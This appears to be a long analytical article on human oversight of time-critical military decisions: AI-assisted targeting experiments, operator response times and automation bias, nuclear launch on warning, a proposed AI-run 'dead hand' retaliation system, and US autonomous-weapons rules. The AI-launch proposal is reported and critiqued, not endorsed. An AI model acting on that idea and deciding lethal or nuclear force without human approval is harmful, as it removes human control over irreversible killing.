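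That would require a machine with accurate confidence, which the students' program had by design. An enemy would try to make that confidence inaccurate. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that is 95% confident it has found an enemy truck when it is pointed at cardboard cut-outs of wheels.

### What did the Air Force's experiments show?

Machine advice can also save time before the final decision. In 2025 the US Air Force tested this in its DASH planning experiments, in which developers built software for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons in combat.

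In the second experiment, DASH 2, seven teams built software to match weapons to targets. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in less than 10 seconds and was about as accurate as people. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, though a single change to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%.

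Major General Robert Claude, who took part in the tests, said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software took about 8 seconds to produce ten plans, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. He added that not all of the software's plans were viable. It might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud.

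DASH 3 involved longer plans, such as sending a bomber to a target with refuelling and other support. Henley gives the official account in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

| Experiment | People alone | Software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, matching weapons to targets | About 16 minutes for 3 plans | About 8 seconds for 10 plans |
| DASH 3, planning a sequence of actions | About 19 minutes, with 48% of plans valid | Under 1 minute, with 97% of plans valid for the best tools |

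Henley also quotes an officer who said that the software in DASH 3 was up to 90% faster than traditional methods. Diena.lt's account of this experiment swaps the 90% and 97% figures. The official figures are also slightly inconsistent, because a 90% cut from 19 minutes leaves nearly 2 minutes, not less than one. The comparison of validity also favours the machines, because it compares the best software with typical human performance.

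Weather was a weakness in DASH 2, and DASH 3 did little to test whether developers had fixed it. Its simulation couldn't fully include weather, so staff introduced effects such as closed airfields by hand. The Air Force reported no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant answers, in DASH 3. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this result with other recent Air Force tests in which planning algorithms had made subtle errors.

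The published times cover how long software takes to produce recommendations but not how long a person takes to check them. In DASH 2, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A person who spent 5 seconds on each of the 300 would need 25 minutes, longer than people took to make their own plans. Software that offers a few good options may therefore save more time than software that offers hundreds.

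One participant in DASH 3 described some of the software's output as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a good starting point. A planner with several minutes can finish the job from there, but a missile-defence operator with 5 seconds can only accept or reject the recommendation.

Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that, in a later experiment, the organisers changed the rules of engagement while the crew was working. This is a good test for any system with preset rules, because software still using the old rules may keep recommending actions that commanders no longer allow. Henley gives no figures for how well the software or the crew adapted.

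### Does it help to show the machine's reasoning?

Operators might check advice faster if they could see how the program had reached it. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in their 2024 experiment with the uncrewed vehicles. In half the trials, the display showed which conditions the program had considered, such as rain, and how each had changed its calculation. Students could then spot errors, such as the program ignoring rain on a vehicle's route.

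When shown the reasoning, students accepted 91% of the right recommendations, compared with about 86% without it. Their correct decisions took 10.7 seconds on average instead of 11.7. But they rejected only 73% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 72% without the reasoning. At a missile battery, the same pattern would mean that operators let fewer missiles through but were hardly any less likely to fire on a misidentified airliner.

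The time saved was also modest. If the reasoning display cut an operator's median response time by the same proportion, it would fall from 10 seconds to about 9.2. On the lognormal curve with a σ of 0.5, the chance of an answer within 8 seconds would then rise from 33% to 39%, and the chance of one within 5 seconds would rise from 8% to 11%.

People might study a program's reasoning more carefully if they had asked to see it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in two experiments with 161 students and a program that was right 80% of the time. When the students could choose, they asked for the reasoning on only about 41% of missions, mostly those they found difficult. Having the choice didn't make their decisions more accurate. In the first experiment, they asked for it about as often on missions marked low-risk as on those marked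 high-risk.

Tatasciore and colleagues then combined results from six experiments with this task. On average, students who saw the reasoning decided faster and accepted more of the right advice, but they also became more inclined to agree and were no better at rejecting wrong advice. Earlier research they cite found that showing the reasoning didn't offset the effects of high time pressure. Displaying the strongest evidence against firing might protect aircraft better, though these experiments didn't test that.

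### Practising for rare mistakes

A good machine makes so few mistakes that its operators rarely see one. If it misidentifies one flagged track in 1,000, a crew would have to handle about 20,000 tracks to see 20 errors. Cowen and Williams recommend regular simulated practice with critical events. They also want systems to require operators to criticise the machine's plans and consider what could go wrong, which would help keep them alert during long quiet periods.

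The second of the 2025 student experiments gives some evidence that practice helps. During the first 50 missions, students who saw the program's reasoning did no better than those who didn't. Among students who had already completed 100 missions, those who saw it decided more accurately and faster. A crew that gets a new display just before going on duty may therefore gain little from it at first.

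Crews can also practise slowly before they practise at full speed. Devitt cites research in which training people to handle uncertain information without a deadline later helped them decide faster. Trainers could replay a simulated hypersonic attack in slow motion, stop it when the computer makes a mistake, and let the crew work out which evidence should have warned them. They could then shorten the time allowed until it matched that of a real attack.

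Trainers also have to decide how often the simulated computer should be wrong. Operators may learn to reject its advice about real missiles if it is wrong half the time, or to approve everything if it is almost never wrong. One compromise is to teach with frequent errors and test with rare ones. A crew that caught all of 30 planted errors could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%, at the 95% confidence level, and might do worse on a kind of error the trainers hadn't thought of.

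### Is approval within seconds a formality?

Critics doubt that any of this can make an approval that takes only a few seconds a real human judgement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* describes a hypothetical naval officer whose console shows 94% confidence that a boat is about to attack an aircraft carrier's group. She has time to read the number but not to ask what might explain the other 6%. She approves an attack on the boat, and the system records that a human made the decision.

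The organisation bases its five-second minimum largely on evidence from drivers taking over from automated cars. It says drivers with less than about 3 seconds can't form even a minimal picture of their surroundings, and that their understanding keeps improving noticeably up to about 7 seconds. It also says the Patriot operator who shot down the Tornado in 2003 had less than 10 seconds, but Britain's Ministry of Defence reported a minute. The incident is therefore weak evidence for a minimum measured in seconds.

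The proposal's exemption for systems that intercept incoming munitions would cover most defences against hypersonic weapons. It would probably have covered the Tornado engagement too, because Patriot had classified the aircraft as a missile. A minimum delay would therefore do little to prevent the kind of error that has killed friendly aircrew.

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, an essay for the US National Defense University, accept that passive monitoring isn't enough. They propose different duties for people at each of five levels of autonomy:

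| Level | What the machine does | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data and makes recommendations | Interpret and check the results |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and predicts outcomes | Question its assumptions and logic |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | Intervene at set points and hold compulsory reviews |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and carries out actions within defined missions | Build in ethical limits and accountability |
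| 5. High | Directs its own actions in complex settings | Test it before use and limit it through doctrine |

The essay's model would also require human approval at set thresholds of escalation, and logs that investigators could check afterwards. Commanders would involve people more deeply when the risk was high and allow more autonomy when time was short. A hypersonic attack near a busy airport meets both conditions, so commanders would still have to decide which mattered more. The essay presents no test results.

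The table is most useful for showing how people's duties change as the time available to respond shrinks. Management by exception looks like level 3, because the operator can intervene. Once there is too little time to intervene, the weapon is in practice at level 4, and responsibility shifts to the people who designed the system and authorised its rules.

The critics are right that compulsory approval would add little if the operator first saw the case a few seconds before the deadline. Annett and Giordano's model might require approval at that point. The requirement could work better if it applied when satellites first reported a launch, because the operator would then have only one or two questions left to answer at the final approval, such as whether an aircraft had since entered the area.

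Forces could test whether a quick approval is a formality by planting wrong recommendations in a simulator. In the 2024 experiment, students rejected more than 70% of the wrong recommendations and failed to accept only 9% to 14% of the right ones. Their approval was more than a formality, but their correct decisions took about 11 seconds on average. A force could repeat the test with trained crews at 30, 10 and 5 seconds. If operators at 5 seconds rejected right and wrong recommendations equally often, their approval would add no judgement, and the commander would in effect have made the human decision when setting the rules.

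## Is launching a different problem from defending?

A missile-defence crew must act before the incoming missile arrives. Officers preparing a strike can usually wait, and if they wait too long, the target normally just gets away. But some launches also have deadlines, and a president deciding whether to retaliate for a nuclear attack may have only minutes.

### What sets the deadline for a launch?

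The deadline for a launch decision often depends on how long a mobile target stays in one place. As an invented example, suppose an enemy missile truck will stay put for 20 minutes. Planning software needs 5 minutes to prepare a strike, and a missile travelling at 2 kilometres per second takes just over 8 minutes to cover 1,000 kilometres. Officers then have between 6 and 7 minutes to decide. The defender's calculation is similar, but the deadline is set by the incoming missile's arrival instead of the truck's departure.

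Faster missiles leave defenders less time to respond but give attackers more time to decide whether to launch. A Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that flies slower than sound, would need more than an hour to cover the same distance, so it would arrive too late even if the strike were approved instantly.

Commanders may prefer to use the time gained to strike sooner, because they rarely know when the truck will leave. At 60 kilometres per hour, it can get a kilometre further away each minute. But approval is a small part of the delay. If officers take 2 minutes to approve the strike, the whole sequence lasts about 15 minutes, so cutting approval to 10 seconds saves less than 2 minutes.

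The attacker's own launcher may also be in danger. A crew that expects an enemy missile in 5 minutes may feel that it must fire or lose its weapons. If the launcher is on a truck and ready to move, the crew could instead drive it 5 kilometres away, but a missile in an underground silo can't be moved.

Delay usually harms an attacker less than a defender, which strengthens the case for management by consent. The exception is when the target is about to fire. If the enemy truck is preparing to launch at a city, people may die because the strike came too late. Officers then face much the same dilemma as an air-defence crew, with the added risk that their own strike starts or widens a war.

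### How fast can planning become?

Planning has traditionally been the slowest part of a hypersonic launch. In 2019, Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory that builds and tests hypersonic gliders, said that a test launch took weeks to plan (ASDNews, *Future Hypersonics Could Be Artificially Intelligent*). It said artificial intelligence could cut this to minutes for weapons in service. Software would produce a flight plan for a person to review and approve. In flight, the glider could correct its course within milliseconds if conditions changed or the target moved.

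Sandia formed a coalition with eight universities to work on this, hoping to finish the basic technology by 2024 and eventually to cut 12 hours of calculation to a millisecond on a small onboard computer. There appears to be no public figure for how long it now takes to plan a hypersonic strike. In the US Air Force's DASH experiments, software planned other kinds of strike in under a minute, but those exercises didn't test the flight of a hypersonic glider, whose path depends on heating and drag as well as distance.

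An officer with 2 minutes can't check the calculations behind the missile's path, so the officer would have to rely on engineers having tested the software thoroughly beforehand. The officer could still ask what the target is, who last saw it and when, whether civilians are nearby, and whether the missile will cross a neutral country. These questions deserve most of the 2 minutes, because a missile on a correctly calculated path can still hit the wrong building.

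Faster planning also doesn't make the information newer. If the last image of the truck is 40 minutes old, a plan that takes 5 minutes to produce still relies on where the truck was 45 minutes earlier. Convery argues in *Intelligence After Next* that armed forces must therefore automate the gathering and analysis of intelligence and build trust in the results. Convery is right that intelligence can be the bottleneck, but more trust would not have helped the Patriot crews of 2003, who trusted their computer too much. If one automated system finds the target, plans the strike and writes the summary on the officer's screen, the officer has no independent evidence to check the summary against.

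### Can an operator change the target after launch?

With slower missiles, some decisions can wait until after launch. In 2015, controllers in Bahrain redirected a circling Tomahawk to a new aim point on a Navy range off California, according to UPI (2015). Raytheon, the missile's maker, said the test showed that several headquarters could control and redirect many missiles at once, but only one missile in the salvo was real, and computers simulated the others.

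The Navy needed people to manage the new Tomahawk after launch from the start. Jones and Guerlain (2004), in *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, note that the missile required operators to monitor and control it in flight. *Operator Support Concepts for Tomahawk Strike Management*, by LoPresto, Pollack and colleagues, describes prototypes that designers used to work out how crews might do this.

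Researchers have tested how many missiles one person can handle. In a two-screen simulation, 42 US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 highly autonomous missiles. They had to reassign missiles to urgent new targets while also doing secondary tasks of varying difficulty. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of what was going on. The researchers compared this with a similar decline in air traffic controllers' performance when they manage 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11.

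The researchers also suggested that, more generally, performance declines sharply once an operator is busy more than 70% of the time. This limit gives a way to estimate the effect of a shorter flight. Suppose each missile needs 4 minutes of attention between launch and impact. A Tomahawk takes about 67 minutes to fly 1,000 kilometres, so an operator who is busy 70% of that time can look after 11 of them. A missile travelling at 2 kilometres per second covers the same distance in just over 8 minutes, so the operator can look after only one. The real difference may be smaller, because less can change in 8 minutes than in 67, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with hypersonic flight times.

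A hypersonic glider also can't circle while its controllers decide what to do, because the area it can still reach keeps shrinking as it slows. Sandia's plan would let a person monitoring the flight switch off the automatic course correction. Unless the weapon can also abort, doing so would presumably leave it flying towards its original target, which may be the wrong place by then.

Some designers want the missile to choose its own target for this reason. Gaudet, Drozd and Furfaro (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Weapons to Targets Assignment in a Hypersonic strike*, consider attacks on mobile forces whose exact position planners may not know at launch. They estimate that the missile's own sensors could see the targets only during the last 8 to 16 seconds of flight. The hypothetical operator with a median response time of 10 seconds would answer within 8 seconds in 33% of cases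 and within 16 seconds in 83%. The time needed to send the image to the operator and the answer back would lower both percentages.

That explains the appeal of letting the missile choose its target, but it doesn't show that the missile would choose well. Gaudet and colleagues assume that the weapon can tell targets apart, which is the assumption that matters most for civilians near the target. If the missile does choose, the last human judgement comes before launch, when someone decides what kinds of target it may attack and where.

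### How long would a president have?

The most serious launch decision is whether to retaliate against a nuclear attack before it lands. Under a policy called launch on warning, a country fires its land-based missiles when its sensors indicate an attack, because the incoming warheads might destroy those missiles in their silos. In the United States, only the president can order such a launch.

Intercontinental ballistic missiles take around 30 minutes to reach their targets, according to IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg. *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) gives about 15 minutes for a ballistic missile launched from a submarine. The president has only part of that time to decide how to respond. If, for illustration, it took 10 minutes to confirm the attack, brief the president and send the order, the president would have 20 minutes to decide in the first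 case and 5 in the second. Lowther and McGiffin estimate that the president would have six minutes at most, but they don't explain how they got this figure.

Hypersonic weapons shorten warning time less than their speed suggests. Tracy and Wright's simulations showed that an intercontinental glider gives about as much warning as a ballistic missile. Warning time is much shorter only when the launcher is close. Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND engineer as saying that a hypersonic cruise missile may arrive six minutes after launch. To arrive that quickly, a Tsirkon would have to be launched from a ship or submarine within about 1,000 kilometres of its target.

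Leaders may also be unable to tell what kind of attack is under way. A glider that can still turn might be heading for a missile field, a naval base or a capital, and its warhead might be conventional or nuclear. A president who assumes the worst might answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. This uncertainty also matters to the side that launches first, because an officer who approves a conventional strike on a nuclear-armed country may leave its leaders with only minutes to decide whether the strike is nuclear.

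Waiting for the impact would settle both questions. A country can wait if enough of its nuclear weapons will survive, and missile submarines at sea are very hard to find. A country with such submarines would have to meet the deadline to save its missiles in silos, but it could still retaliate hours later.

A president considering using nuclear weapons first has even less need to hurry. An expert quoted in NTI's *Risky Business* sees little benefit in leaving the decision to one person when time isn't critical, and suggests requiring the president to consult the cabinet and military advisers.

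### What did people do in a simulated nuclear crisis?

No president has ever had to decide whether to retaliate against an incoming nuclear attack, so Sharon Weiner, a political scientist, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at IFSH, built a virtual-reality simulation of that decision called *The Nuclear Biscuit*. The participant plays the US president. Sensors indicate an incoming nuclear attack, advisers describe the options, and the participant must decide before the attack destroys America's land-based missiles.

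Weiner and Kütt observed the participants between September and December 2021. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security lists them as Princeton students and policy professionals from Washington. After an earlier demonstration, The New York Times described a 15-minute time limit, while notes to a later interview with Weiner mention seven minutes. The longer figure may include time for warnings and briefings.

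According to Riles in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, the interview with Weiner, two-thirds of participants launched, often escalating the conflict, even when advisers had warned them about uncertainty or a possible false alarm. In ISPR's *’15 minutes to save the world’*, a repost of an article in The Guardian, Kütt says that most people chose an escalatory option and "only very few decided not to respond". If two-thirds launched, the remaining third is more than "very few", but Kütt was speaking of the participants up to that point, so the two accounts may cover different groups.

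Weiner told The Guardian that people wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway. She also found that they fell back on familiar military language, tried to protect the missiles and gave less weight to human survival. In a seminar summary published by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, Weiner and Kütt conclude that their results cast doubt on how rationally any president would respond to an incoming strike.

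That conclusion is plausible, but students and policy professionals aren't presidents, and a headset can't reproduce the fear of a real attack. The launch rate also doesn't show how many participants would have launched with an hour to think. One of the project's main backers is Global Zero, which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons, so it's important that others can check the results against the raw data. Weiner and Kütt (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025) deposited transcripts of the participants' actions and interviews in a research archive, scheduled for release in December 2025.

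The list of options may have mattered as much as the time pressure. Participants in the simulation saw three ways to respond. Doing nothing wasn't listed, so they had to think of it themselves. Weiner later ran a separate survey experiment, described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. More people chose not to launch when the list included that option. Some of them would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths.

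Adding a worse option can have the opposite effect. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes surveys in which 2,957 American adults read about an invented war with Iran that the United States was expected to win. They first chose between continuing the ground war and dropping a nuclear bomb on a city, which would kill 100,000 civilians in some versions and 2 million in others. Everyone then saw both bombs alongside the ground war. Scientific American reports that people who had rejected a nuclear strike often switched to the smaller bomb once they could compare it with the larger one.

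These respondents had no deadline and were considering first use, not retaliation. Giving a president more time would therefore not be enough to prevent this kind of error. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, propose printing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strike options and in the same format. These added options would take almost no time to read. Designers of conventional planning software could do the same, so that an officer who receives ten strike plans also sees the choice not to strike.

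### Should a machine be able to retaliate?

Lowther and McGiffin draw a different lesson from the shortage of time. They fear that a surprise attack could kill American leaders or cut their communications before they could respond. If an enemy believed this would work, the threat of retaliation would no longer deter it. They therefore suggest that the United States may need an automated system. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. Artificial intelligence would detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and order the launch.

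In *Strangelove redux*, Field (2019) summarised this proposal as giving artificial intelligence control of the launch button. The AI would have control at the moment of launch, but a president would have approved the responses beforehand. The proposal resembles Devitt's advance control directive for weapons, but far more is at stake if the people who wrote the directive failed to foresee something.

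The "dead hand" in the title refers to Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s that could launch the remaining nuclear missiles once leaders had activated it. Lowther and McGiffin cite a former commander of Russia's missile forces who says it still works. The system they propose would go further by assessing the incoming attack and selecting the response itself.

Lowther and McGiffin also consider three alternatives. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on trucks and trains. It could improve its intelligence and attack first when an enemy seemed about to strike. Or it could place missiles close to its rivals, so that they would have equally little time to respond and might agree to arms control. They find serious drawbacks in all three. They concede that artificial intelligence often fails and has no series of nuclear wars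 to learn from, and they say their main concern is the loss of time, whichever remedy the country chooses.

O'Brien (2019) replies in *Whither Skynet* that the loss of time is exaggerated. He argues that long-range gliders fly more slowly, which gives leaders extra time, and that submarines have been able to launch cruise missiles at Washington from nearby for decades. This is a good answer to the claim that hypersonic gliders have created a new emergency, but a weaker one to the older danger of a close-range attack, which he would address with dispersed leaders and backup command posts.

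His objection to the automation itself is stronger. Lowther and McGiffin mention a computer that mastered the board game Go, but in Go both players can see every piece. In a crisis, an enemy would try to feed false information to American sensors, and even a conventional war could damage the satellites and networks that report nuclear launches. If a sensor stopped reporting, the system would have to determine whether the cause was a fault, a conventional attack or the start of a nuclear one. Treating the silence as an attack might start a nuclear war by mistake, while ignoring it might cause the system to fail in the situation that was supposed to justify it.

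Automation also does little against weapons that are hard to detect, which make up much of the threat that Lowther and McGiffin describe. A computer can react within a second of a warning, but it has nothing to react to if a stealthy cruise missile goes undetected until it explodes.

The consequences of error also favour waiting. A country that retaliates too late may lose its silo-based missiles, while a mistaken retaliation could kill millions of people and provoke a real attack. O'Brien suggests giving submarine commanders a letter of last resort, a sealed instruction to follow if their government has been destroyed. Like the automated system, the letter contains a decision that a leader made in advance, but the commander who opens it can take hours or days to confirm that the government has gone.

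O'Brien still sees a use for artificial intelligence in sorting intelligence for human analysts. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet ship at a nuclear storage site and later in Cuba, but nobody connected them until after the Cuban missile crisis. Software that linked such evidence sooner could give leaders more time, provided they could still question what it found.

### What have the United States and China agreed?

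On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. An automatic launch without human approval would be very hard to reconcile with that commitment.

The commitment is political and has no legal force. The two presidents signed no treaty and set up no inspections, and Biden left office two months later. In 2026 either government could still abandon it without formally withdrawing from anything. Russia, which has Perimeter, was not part of the commitment.

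The commitment's wording is also loose enough that a supporter of Lowther and McGiffin's system could claim that a president who approved the responses in advance had kept control of the decision. The commitment does not prevent software from assessing the warning or drawing up the options either, even though a president with six minutes to decide might have little else to rely on.

The commitment does not cover conventional launches. China could honour it and still let software approve the launch of a conventionally armed DF-17, but American officers watching the missile approach might have to guess whether its warhead was nuclear.

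## What do the rules allow, and what is disputed?

American policy doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the Department of Defense to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because the requirement covers commanders as well as operators, the judgement can come hours before an attack, when a commander decides whether to enable automatic fire.

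The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement changes with the circumstances. Those circumstances include the time available to engage, so an operator with 5 seconds might meet the standard with far less thought than one with 5 minutes.

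When the Pentagon issued the current version of the directive, Michael Horowitz, who ran its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. The directive sets requirements for design, testing and training, and some weapons must also pass a review by senior officials.

### Which weapons can skip the senior review?

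The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Patriot's semi-automatic mode works this way. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets on its own once activated. If an operator can stop its engagements, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. This arrangement is close to what engineers call management by exception.

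A new autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering on that list. These officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for the risk of hitting the wrong objects and that lawyers have reviewed it. They also look for realistic testing against an enemy trying to defeat the weapon.

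A defensive weapon can skip both approvals if it meets all of these conditions:

- An operator supervises it.
- It fires at equipment and not at people.
- It provides local defence.
- It intercepts attacks that are time-critical or that try to overwhelm the defence with numbers.
- It protects an installation with people in it, or a ship, aircraft or vehicle with people on board.

The weapon can be some distance from the installation if a network connects them. A separate exemption covers the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

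The exemption waives only the senior review. The armed services must still test exempt weapons, have lawyers review them and train their operators, and officials must record why a weapon is exempt. The standard of appropriate human judgement still applies.

The hypothetical battery defending a port would easily meet most of the conditions, because the port has people in it, a Tsirkon is equipment, and there is little time to respond. It is less certain that an operator could supervise the battery. The Department of Defense defines supervision as the ability to stop engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but it sets no minimum number of seconds for the operator to act.

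Supervising a launch can be easier than approving it, because Patriot crews can abort an interceptor in flight. Suppose the battery's decision window is zero, so the interceptor must launch at once, and it then flies for 20 seconds. If the abort command works until just before impact, an operator with a median response time of 10 seconds and a σ of 0.5 has a 92% chance of deciding in time to use it. The same operator could not have approved the launch in time. An abort in a large attack still wastes a scarce interceptor, and a hurried operator may abort the wrong one.

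If the crew can't abort the interceptor after launch, the operator can prevent only later mistakes. A lenient official might still count this as supervision, because switching the system off limits the total damage, but that damage is hard to call acceptable if a single shot could bring down an airliner. The directive is unclear on this point, so it is least certain that the exemption applies when operators have the least time to respond, even though those short response times are the strongest reason for having it.

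### Would a national missile shield qualify?

Some parts of Golden Dome, the planned shield for the United States, would probably qualify for the exemption. A Patriot battery beside an air base, for example, is local defence of an installation. A shield over the whole country fits the wording much less well, because a city isn't an installation in the usual military sense. A Pentagon lawyer could point out that the exemption allows networked defence and that the network protects many installations at once, but under that reading the word "local" would mean very little.

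Interceptors in orbit are even harder to fit within the rules. They would try to hit a missile soon after launch, thousands of kilometres from anything they were protecting. At that point nobody can be sure whether the missile is heading for a base, a city or another country, so the Pentagon would struggle to show that the interceptor was defending a particular installation.

An interceptor that doesn't qualify can still go ahead if the senior officials approve it. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. General Guetlein's target of an operational capability by the summer of 2028 gives the programme a reason to ask for a waiver.

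Designers could also avoid the review by having an operator select a group of targets. The directive counts "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" as a specific target group, but not a type of aircraft. By the same logic, an operator who approves the interception of six missiles that satellites have just detected has selected a group, and the weapon stays semi-autonomous even if a computer decides which interceptor to fire at each missile. But an officer who permits fire at any missile leaving a certain country has approved a class of targets, which makes the weapon autonomous.

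In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It's unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks nearby. Missile defenders would face the same problem if a seventh missile appeared a minute after the operator had approved intercepting the first six. Requiring a new approval would ensure that the operator actually made the decision, but the seventh missile might get through.

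### What changed in 2026?

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without announcement, new doctrine on how American forces choose targets. Bloomberg News reviewed the document in June, in a report carried by NDTV. The doctrine describes current systems as ones in which a person initiates actions, and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would be a move from management by consent to management by exception. The doctrine also says that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems.

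The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and leaves commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It mainly covers choosing what to attack, where waiting for a person usually does less harm than in missile defence. Doctrine doesn't replace the directive, so a weapon that fitted the new vision would still need the approvals the directive requires.

On 5 June a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, then ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no updated version appears to have become public by early December 2026. An unpublished update may exist, since the Pentagon did not release its April doctrine either. The 2023 text remains the best public guide to how the Pentagon treats time-critical defence, and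 outsiders can't tell whether officials have since widened the exemption to cover Golden Dome.

People disagree about how much the update matters. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he feared the Pentagon would move too fast, and he wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for details. Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, was less worried because he expects the armed forces to want reliable weapons, but he would still like Congress to write the central role of people into law.

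The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill goes some way towards that. It would forbid the military to let AI decide on the use of nuclear weapons, or to plan attacks with AI unless people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". But the bill repeats this phrase from the directive without explaining it, so it would give the standard more legal force without making it clearer. The bill's requirement to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress might be more useful. If the reports covered engagements that crews stopped in time, they would provide evidence that is almost entirely missing from the public record of air defence.

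Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a target of October 2027 for a first capability and writes that the command needs authorization from Congress. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes the command as still a concept, but says that the president can create it under existing law and that only the special buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The planning memo deals with appointments, powers and deadlines, and none of its published milestones changes who approves a shot.

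Throughout these changes, the Pentagon has said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Directive 3000.09 does not maintain this, although one official told NOTUS that it does. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human action, and it gives some of those weapons an easier route into service. Patriot's automatic mode and the Aegis Auto-Special doctrine already fire unless the crew stops them. The official's statement is accurate only if "in the loop" means that a person takes part at some point, perhaps by switching the system on.

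Another gap concerns the software that feeds the weapon. CSIS argues that officials should treat the whole software chain that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. In a networked shield like Golden Dome, an operator might approve every shot and still depend on a distant program that had already classified which tracks were missiles. If the Pentagon reviewed only the interceptor and its launcher, it could call the weapon semi-autonomous and overlook the program that made the most important judgement.

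### Is 90 seconds too short for a person?

The best-known public argument about these rules, between Anthropic and the Pentagon, used a hypersonic missile as its example. Anthropic supplied its AI model Claude for the Pentagon's classified networks but refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons. They fell out publicly in February 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds that the technology isn't yet reliable enough for such weapons, and the company also insisted that people make the final decision to use force, according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV.

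Better test results could address the objection about reliability, but not the objection that a person should decide however good the machine is.

In March 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, argued on the All-In podcast for allowing more autonomy. He said that 90 seconds may be too little time for a person to respond to a Chinese missile, and that firing in space carries little risk. Under the directive, the holder of his post is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development.

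Michael was talking about firing in space, so his "90 seconds" makes more sense as the time available to hit the rocket while it is still climbing than as the whole time between launch and impact. A missile from China would take far longer than 90 seconds to reach the American mainland. The long-range glider in Tracy and Wright's simulation flew for more than 20 minutes. If the figure does refer to the climb, the deadline is short because the defender has chosen to intercept so early, and the weapon's later speed has little to do with it.

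That early shot is attractive because a climbing rocket is bright and easy to see from space, and destroying it stops the glider or warhead before it separates. The remaining 20 minutes are also of little use until the United States has an interceptor that can hit a glider in flight. If the Glide Phase Interceptor works, there would be time for another shot after a missed early one, so waiting for a person to decide would be less risky.

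Whether 90 seconds is too short also depends on how much of that time the operator gets. HMS Gloucester's crew finished a whole engagement in about 90 seconds. On the lognormal curve with a median of 10 seconds, an operator who had all 90 seconds would have a more than 99.9% chance of answering in time. But if sensors and computers need 15 seconds and the interceptor needs 60 to reach the rocket, the operator has 15 seconds and a 79% chance. If the interceptor needs 70 seconds, the operator has 5 seconds and an 8% chance. These figures are invented, but they show that the argument depends on where the interceptors are when the rocket launches. More satellites, spaced more closely, could give the operator more time, but would cost more.

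Michael's claim about low risk has some merit. There are no airliners in space, so a mistake like USS Vincennes shooting down an airliner can't happen there. The expected-loss model counted a wrongful engagement as five times as bad as a missed attack, so automatic fire beat waiting for approval only when at least 83% of flagged tracks were hostile. If a wrongful engagement in space were only half as bad as a missed attack, the threshold would fall to 33%.

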